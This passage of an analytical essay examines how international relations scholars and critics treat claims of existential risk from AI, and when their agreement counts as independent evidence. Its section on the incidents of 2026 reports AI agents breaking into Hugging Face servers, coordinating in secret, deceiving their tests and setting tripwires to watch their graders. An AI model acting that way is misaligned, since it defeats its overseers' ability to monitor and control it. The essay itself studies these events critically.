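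The same kind of language has therefore accompanied different rules. States have also agreed to bans without it, as they did in 1995 with blinding laser weapons, which nobody considered an existential threat. As with Sears's cases, how much states want a weapon may matter more than how people describe it. To separate the two, scholars would have to compare weapons of similar military value that people described differently.

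### Whether speculation crowds out present harms

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social side of technology rather than international relations, reviewed academic writing on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI that used terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 items, 45 of them duplicates. They used the abstracts to cut the remaining 188 to 110, then dropped 29 that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81 papers.

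They asked how the papers defined AI and its risks, how the papers handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions they considered. Many papers treated humans and machines as competitors. A sizable share connected loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them.

Numerical forecasts were common too. Leonard Dung, who later wrote with Rendall about the race to superintelligence, argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Simon Goldstein, who later applied Fearon's bargaining model to AI, speculated with a colleague that language agents could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make their authors look like experts who can calculate the future. If so, both alarming numbers and reassuring ones like Goldstein's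 can mislead.

Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics that AI depends on. Thorstad did, arguing that physical limits and scarce resources would slow AI's improvement. So did Leggett, who compared superintelligence to a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit.

This is a good criticism, because a forecast that ignores the supply of chips leaves out something that could prove it wrong. It applies less well to international relations scholars, who have studied data centres, armies and the skills a country needs to use AI. The finding about consciousness also does not affect the main argument for misalignment, because OpenAI's boat-racing program pursued the wrong goal without being conscious.

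The review's search terms did not include "alignment" or "loss of control", so it could have missed technical papers on how systems resist correction. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that critics seem to publish mostly outside the two databases. They report most of their findings with words such as "many" instead of counts.

They also did not measure whether speculation crowds out attention to other problems. They reason that politicians and the public have limited attention, so time spent on one possible future leaves less for other problems. That may be true of a single parliamentary debate, but concern about one danger of AI can also lead people to look into others. A direct test might compare how much time legislators spent on algorithmic discrimination before and after the warnings of 2023.

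O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, gives examples of harms that critics fear people will neglect, including an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates and a Palestinian whose neighbourhood automated weapons target. These harms share a cause with some possible future ones, because in each case an organisation lets a system make or shape decisions that the people affected cannot correct. Outside testing, public reports of accidents and supervisors with time to disagree with the machine could help with both.

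Other remedies help with either present harms to workers or the risk of losing control of AI, but not both. Checking for unfair treatment of workers would not reveal a system's hidden goals, and limiting the computing power used in training would not slow the pace of work in a warehouse. Legislators therefore have to choose how to divide their time and money.

### What companies gain from defining the danger

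O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that AI companies benefit from warning about the technology they build. Their leaders become "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that he thinks conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated power. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both reinforce the image of AI as supremely capable.

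Raluca Csernatoni, who studies technology and European security at Carnegie Europe, made a similar argument from within security studies. In her 2025 essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, she wrote that speculative scenarios about superintelligence legitimise the dominance of technology companies. She thought the key question about the vision of an all-transforming AI was "whom it exactly serves".

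*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives an example of this authority. During the Cold War, analysts developed thresholds for how much risk society would accept from nuclear systems. Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI, so laboratories and AI safety organisations have proposed their own. Miles Brundage's finding that three leading laboratories may relax their safeguards if competitors do supports the complaint. A company that sets its own risk limit, measures its own compliance and can loosen the limit under pressure has great authority over how much danger everyone else must accept.

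The critics have less evidence about motives. O'Sullivan calls the shift of attention to hypothetical catastrophe "neither accidental nor benign". In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch compares AI executives to tobacco executives, but thinks the AI executives more likely noticed the power of the existential risk story than planned it in a secret meeting. One weakness of the comparison is that cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product was deadly, whereas some AI companies say theirs might be.

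Companies also spend money to avoid the rules that such warnings might produce. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign against AI regulation. *Notes on a consequential few days*, a post on LessWrong, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions attacking the legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. This spending suggests that fear of AI doesn't reliably bring companies the light regulation they want. It doesn't clear them of the charge, though, since a company can gain authority from warning of a danger while opposing any law that would limit that danger.

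One of O'Sullivan's examples counts against his argument. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its firmest duties on the developers of the largest models, which O'Sullivan sees as misplaced attention. Yet concern about extreme risks had led the government to demand information from the companies that are said to profit from that concern.

### When the origin of a claim matters

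*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the existential risk thesis "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. Even if that is right, the thesis could still be true. Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from or who benefits from it is the genetic fallacy.

An example with invented numbers shows what a listener can and cannot infer from a speaker's interest. Suppose 20 of the 100 houses on a street have leaking roofs, and a roofer who needs work tells all 100 owners that their roofs leak. An owner learns nothing from this, because the roofer would have said it anyway, so the chance of a leak stays at 20 per cent rather than falling to zero. Now suppose an inspector with nothing to sell checks every house, finds 18 of the 20 leaks and wrongly reports leaks in 8 sound roofs. An owner warned by the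 inspector has an 18 in 26 chance of a leak, or about 69 per cent.

The origin of a claim therefore matters when people have to rely on the speaker's word. If a company would warn about superintelligence to impress investors, whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. People still have to examine the systems and the arguments.

Some critics do examine the arguments. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, an attack on existential risk studies, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) complains that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. These objections don't depend on who made the original claim. But the second overlooks instrumental convergence, which does not require domination to be the ultimate purpose.

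Many warnings also come from people who do not work for AI companies, and these are harder to explain by what the companies gain. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that both are notable scientists who make some of the strongest claims about AI's dangers. Such people may have other interests, including attention and research money, and Cremer and Kemp note that millionaires and billionaires provide a disproportionate share of the field's funding.

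### Critics after the incidents of 2026

Csernatoni's work is useful for judging whether critics changed their minds, because she wrote about the dangers of AI both before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2025 she wrote that fears of imminent AGI or superintelligence "remain speculative in nature" and "lack robust scientific support".

Some of the change in emphasis came before the break-in was public. In *When AI Agents Attack*, published on 6 July, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) described autonomous agents as increasingly common in cyberspace. They wanted the European Union to monitor such agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models.

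By November Csernatoni was treating the behaviour of AI systems as a serious danger. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026), her essay for the online magazine War on the Rocks, describes how AI agents coordinated with one another and used deception to get round the limits of their tests. Some set hidden tripwires to observe whatever was grading them, although they understood that this could end their runs. Others refused to join in. She warns readers not to attribute loyalty or fear to the agents, but finds it more troubling that deception could arise without malice.

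She explains the danger using the work of Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote under the threat of nuclear war. Anders used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can build and what they can imagine or take responsibility for. His work shows that critical thinkers had their own reasons to take human extinction seriously long before AI companies had anything to gain from the subject.

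Csernatoni's opinion of the companies has hardly changed. She writes that they still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them, and that their new calls to slow development may become "performative restraint". The incident gave her better evidence for this view. The agents' unauthorised communication had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but its significance became clear only after a security alert in July. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that three outside researchers then investigated over six days and published a 91-page report. They could investigate only because OpenAI chose to give them access.

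She has not withdrawn her earlier view, and she doesn't have to, because someone can doubt that superintelligence is near and still fear the agents that already exist. But her argument now focuses more on what AI systems have done and less on whose interests the stories about them serve. She also wants defence ministries to act before groups of such agents enter the chain of command.

Other critics attribute the incident to careless engineering. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, points to weaknesses in the test environment and publicly exposed login details. She argues that describing the agents in human terms protects OpenAI from questions about these blunders and even wins it admiration. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, similarly describes the phrase "escaping containment" as flattering to the company. In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao describes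 a dispute between people who see an early machine civilisation and people who see an ordinary security failure.

The engineering failures do not rule out misaligned behaviour. Exposed passwords help explain how the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, while the way OpenAI trained and tested the agents may explain why they tried. Fixing only the passwords would still leave agents inclined to look for another way out.

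## Whether the uptake is independent evidence

AI researchers warned about losing control of AI before most international relations scholars did, so the scholars' agreement is a further reason to believe the warning only if they looked into the risk themselves. In the example of the leaking roofs, an honest inspector's warning gave the owner good reason to expect a leak. A second inspector who climbed up and looked could make the owner surer, but one who had only read the first inspector's report would give the owner no further reason to expect one.

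The doubt about independence mainly concerns misaligned AI. Security scholars did their own research on operational loss of control, using military accidents such as those involving Patriot missile crews in Iraq, so their warnings about speed and automation bias did not depend on AI safety researchers' views about superintelligence.

### When a second opinion counts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers tell an outsider no more than the guru does, even if the guru is usually right. To find out whether a second expert's agreement adds anything, Goldman compares two chances:

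ratio = (chance that the second expert agrees if the first is right) ÷ (chance that the second expert agrees if the first is wrong)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who adopts only 40 per cent of the guru's opinions, if they are as likely to adopt a false opinion as a true one.

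Goldman describes two ways to get a ratio above 1. The second expert can reach the conclusion separately, like a second eyewitness or someone who runs another experiment. Or the second expert can start from the first one's reasons, look for objections the first missed, and agree only after answering them. In both cases, the second expert could notice if the first was wrong.

In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly (2011) considers the old argument that God probably exists because so many people believe it, and asks what best explains such agreement. If ten people work out a sum separately and nine of them get 138, the best explanation is that the answer is 138. If eight of the nine copied from the other one, the copying explains why they agree, whether or not the answer is right.

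A second opinion can be useful even if it is based on less evidence than the first. Kelly describes two people who estimate what share of the marbles in an urn are black, one after watching ten draws and the other after watching six different ones. Suppose the first person saw seven black marbles in ten draws and the second saw two in six. Together they saw nine in sixteen, so the first person's estimate should fall from 70 to about 56 per cent. If the second person had watched six of the same ten draws, the first would have no reason to change the estimate.

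Weatherson (2021) similarly argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that someone who would defer to either of two experts still cannot tell how to combine their opinions without some view of how the experts are related, including how much evidence they share.

### A worked example

Suppose people are developing advanced AI in 1,000 worlds, and in 50 of them there is a serious danger of losing control of it. Before hearing from anyone, a person who doesn't know which of these worlds they are in should put the chance of danger at 5 per cent.

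Suppose the danger is real in 50 of 1,000 possible worlds, and AI researchers issue warnings in 80 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 20 per cent of the safe ones. Warnings are four times as likely if the danger is real. But researchers warn in 40 dangerous worlds and 190 safe ones, so someone who hears a warning should put the chance that the danger is real at 40 in 230, or about 17 per cent.

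After researchers issue a warning, international relations scholars respond to it. If the scholars study the matter independently, they might agree with the warning 60 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, a ratio of 3. If they mostly follow the researchers, those figures might be 60 and 50 per cent, a ratio of only 1.2.

| What people have heard | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | Chance of danger |
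|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| AI researchers warn | 40 | 190 | about 17% |
| An independent discipline agrees | 24 | 38 | about 39% |
| A discipline that mostly follows them agrees | 24 | 95 | about 20% |

All the inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example shows only how much independence matters. A discipline that reached its view independently raises the chance by more than 20 percentage points, while one that followed the researchers raises it by about 3. These increases also depend on the starting point. Someone who began at 50 per cent would reach 80 after the researchers' warning, then 92 if the discipline was independent or 83 if it followed them.

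Counting each article as separate evidence makes the error worse. Ten independent articles, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6, enough to raise the chance from 17 to about 57 per cent. But if all ten repeat the same few researchers, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one article, which would leave the chance near 20 per cent.

### Whom the scholars cite

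Footnotes give some idea of how independent the scholars are. Rendall and colleagues draw on two largely separate literatures. They cite Fearon's 1995 article, Payne and Johnson for the claim that uncertainty about who would win can lead to war. They cite the political scientist Dale Copeland for the claim that states have started wars to stop a rival's rise. Almost all of this work is about war and strategy.

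Their sources on misalignment are Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Their section on the alignment problem also cites a few international relations texts, but none of these supports the claim that an advanced system would have goals its makers did not intend. They cite Ayoub and Payne's 2016 article for the point that people and AI might each have a reason to strike first, and Rendall's article on the atomic bomb for a warning about complacency. They cite Fearon to argue against him.

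Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI systems that do not make power a priority will lose influence to those that do. They compare arguments of this kind to neorealism, the school of Waltz and Mearsheimer, but this argument comes from outside international relations theory. Their sources for it are a paper by Dan Hendrycks on natural selection among AI systems, an article by two of them, and a chapter in a volume on AI safety. The resemblance to neorealism may help political scientists understand the argument, but it is not additional evidence for it.

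The authors' backgrounds support the same conclusion. Five of the works discussed earlier treat misaligned AI as a serious danger and either reached foreign-policy readers or used international relations theory: the paper by Rendall and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Simon Goldstein's paper on war between humanity and AI, Bengio's essay for the Aspen Strategy Group, and Davidson's article in the *Journal of Democracy*. Of the nine people who wrote them, three are philosophers, three are researchers on AI or its risks, two (Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) have run technology companies, and only Rendall is a scholar of international relations. A different selection would give a different count, since the political scientists Gunitsky, Sears and Deudney also took the danger seriously.

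Barnett proposes in *Belief Dependence* that two people's opinions are worth only as much as one as evidence if an outsider who learned the first could predict the second with certainty. Dung had already predicted that AI would disempower humanity, and had written *Against racing to AGI* with Hellrigel-Holderbaum in 2025. Readers of those papers could have guessed what the two would say about misalignment in 2026. Rendall's view was harder to predict because he had spent years on nuclear deterrence, although someone who expects deterrence to fail eventually may be more willing than most to believe in another catastrophe.

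Funding can also make opinions less independent. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Perry World House and RAND disclose philanthropic gifts, which raise the same worry about their collection, but its authors disagree with one another too much for donors to have chosen the conclusions.

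The incidents of 2026 create a different kind of dependence. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules, and they cite OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute. Gunitsky and Csernatoni also wrote about the break-in. The reports are public, and a reader who is already more worried because of them should not become more worried still because political scientists read them too. The scholars add something only where they notice an implication that the investigators missed, as Gunitsky may have done in comparing the agents to soldiers whom a government must control.

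### Which premises the discipline can judge

The case for the risk has several premises, and the scholars know much more about some than others, so it is too broad to say simply that they agree with it.

| Premise | What international relations scholars know for themselves |
|---|---|
| AI will become capable enough to escape human control | Little about whether it will, more about how long armies and economies take to use new technology |
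| It will have unintended goals and resist correction | Very little beyond comparisons, such as the one with disobedient generals |
| States and companies will build it before anyone solves that problem | A great deal about security dilemmas and arms races, less about companies |
| Governments will fail to prevent or contain the result | A great deal about treaties, inspection and crises |

Another invented example shows why this division matters. The capability premise has a probability of 50 per cent. If it is true, misalignment has a probability of 40 per cent. Racing and institutional failure then have a probability of 50 per cent each, given that the premises before them are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

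If scholars showed from their own research that racing and institutional failure were more likely than people thought, at 80 per cent each, the total would rise to about 13 per cent. Even if they proved both premises, the total could not exceed 20 per cent, because that is the chance of capability and misalignment together. But if they found that governments would contain a misaligned system nine times out of ten, the total would fall to 1 per cent. In this example, international relations research can therefore rule out most of the estimated risk, but it cannot establish a high risk without AI research.

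The example is simpler than the real problem. A laboratory with no rivals could still lose control of a system, so racing worsens the danger but is not necessary for it. The premises also affect one another, since a government that believed in misalignment might be less willing to race.

Sears is the best example of a scholar who reached part of the conclusion independently. He based his theory of why great powers fail to act on threats to all humanity largely on the history of nuclear and biological weapons, and he finished his dissertation in 2022, so he could not have been following the warnings of 2023. But he shared some of his evidence about AI itself with everyone else, since his case study begins in 2014, the year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. His work is therefore a separate reason to expect a poor response to dangerous AI, but it adds little independent support for the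 view that AI will be dangerous.

Fearon examined what AI writers say about nuclear weapons and rejected it, citing Aschenbrenner's essay and *Superintelligence Strategy* as examples. He was plainly not just following them, so if he had examined the argument about misalignment and found it convincing, his agreement would have been some independent evidence for it. But he said he had no considered views on AI systems that act as agents of their own, so neither side can count him as a supporter. His chapter bears on the risk of losing control only indirectly, because states that believed him would have less reason to race.

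### What checking adds

A defender of the scholars can reply that nearly everyone borrows claims from other fields. Political scientists, for example, take their account of nuclear winter from climate scientists without being criticized for it. Scholars who examine a borrowed claim and still accept it have done more than repeat it.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey developed this reply in a 2013 chapter, and Barnett explains it with the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If he copies without thinking, his answer adds no evidence to hers. But he might first check some of her working, or at least ask himself whether she is usually right. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and argues that Chad's agreement then adds some evidence, because he might have refused to copy.

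Kelly makes a related point about beliefs that people keep for years. A schoolboy who copies an answer early in an exam and hands it in at the end shows no sign of having thought about it. But someone who takes a belief from others and keeps it through later experience and reflection might have given it up if it were false, so its survival is some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how critically the person held the belief.

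Security scholars do seem to think the claims through for themselves. Horowitz set superintelligence aside, Weisiger declined to say how likely AGI was, and many participants at the Perry World House conference wanted better evidence. Because people in the discipline often decline to accept a claim, their acceptance is stronger evidence than that of the guru's followers. Rendall and colleagues also report evidence that does not help their case, including Rose Hadshar's finding that nobody can be very confident either way.

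Checking a claim helps only if the checker could have found a mistake in it. A scholar of arms races can notice that a model rests on the assumption that rivals want security more than dominance, but would find it much harder to spot a mistaken assumption about how training gives a system its goals. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions in a field, such as whether AI systems will resist correction, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what the leading researchers make of it. A political scientist who reads widely can become expert on the secondary questions, and can fairly report that AI researchers are divided and that many who worry do not work for AI companies. Such reading is a useful check on the sources, but it is a weaker check than examining the AI systems directly.

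Careful people can also share an error. Barnett describes two methods of telling a chick's sex, each right 90 per cent of the time. One person uses the first method and says that a particular chick is female. Millions use the second and say it is male. Everyone is competent and has good reason to trust their method. But if nobody ever misapplies a method, the millions provide no more evidence than one of them would, and an outsider should think the two answers about equally likely. Political scientists who accept that misalignment is a risk because they find the same argument by Bostrom or Carlsmith persuasive are in a similar position. Each may have read the argument critically, but if it has a flaw that is hard for a political scientist to see, most of them will miss it.

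Perry World House and RAND wanted their collection to strengthen "ties across intellectual communities interested in AI and international security". Such ties let scholars question AI researchers directly and so check their claims better. But the two groups will also share more of their evidence, so it will be less surprising if they later agree. Scholars could stay more independent by doing work that AI researchers are badly placed to do, such as running war games with military officers.

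Allowing for all this, a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1 seems reasonable for international relations scholars' claims about misalignment, and a higher one for their claims about racing and institutions. If someone already knew the AI researchers' arguments, learning that political scientists accept them should make that person only slightly more worried about misaligned goals. The scholars' claims about racing and institutions might give the same person good reason to become more pessimistic about governments.

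### The same test for scholars who dismiss the danger

The same reasoning applies when a discipline rejects the warning. In the example that began at 5 per cent, an independent discipline might be three times as likely to reject the warning if the danger were not real than if it were. Its rejection would then lower the chance from 17 to about 7 per cent. If the discipline had mostly borrowed its doubts, the ratio might be only 1.2, and the chance would fall to about 15 per cent.

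Much of the early doubt originated with AI researchers. When Horowitz and Johnson set advanced AI aside between 2018 and 2020, they relied on those researchers' estimates of how far off it was. Researchers have since shortened their forecasts, so the early dismissals rest on an opinion that many of its original holders have given up. Horowitz and Johnson also aren't two independent sources for the view that AGI is distant, because both were reporting views from the same field.

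Lindsay's doubts come partly from his own research on how armed forces use technology, which gives him some evidence for his view that people will go on choosing goals and weighing values. He also charges that companies profit from belief in superintelligence, but that would be equally true whether or not the danger was real, so it is little evidence either way. He took his deepest objection, that computers do not care about anything, from Haugeland. Philosophers and computer scientists are better placed than security scholars to judge both that objection and Bostrom's argument.

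The doubters at the Perry World House conference were not fully independent of one another either. They met together, and the organisers' report drew on a shared set of *Foreign Affairs* essays about an AI race. Their agreement that AGI would emerge gradually should count for more than one opinion but much less than one per participant.

Silence can also be evidence. In the worked example, an independent discipline fails to endorse the researchers' warning in 40 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 80 per cent of the safe ones. If failing to endorse it always meant saying nothing, silence would lower the chance of danger from 17 to about 10 per cent. The apparent lack of articles on loss of control in *International Security* and *Security Studies* should lower it much less, because slow peer review and referees who want data would keep such articles out of print in dangerous worlds as well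 as safe ones.

Some sceptics have knowledge that most AI researchers lack. Steckler commanded a company and knows how much of its equipment needed people to operate it. Ding has studied how long industries took to reorganise around electricity, and Fearon has studied how nuclear states deter invasion. These points come from their own work, so they deserve more weight than a general remark that superintelligence sounds like science fiction. But they concern how quickly AI will spread, how much its owner could gain from it, and whether it could defeat an army. To judge whether a capable system would have the wrong goals, the sceptics depend on other fields as much as the scholars who raise the alarm do.
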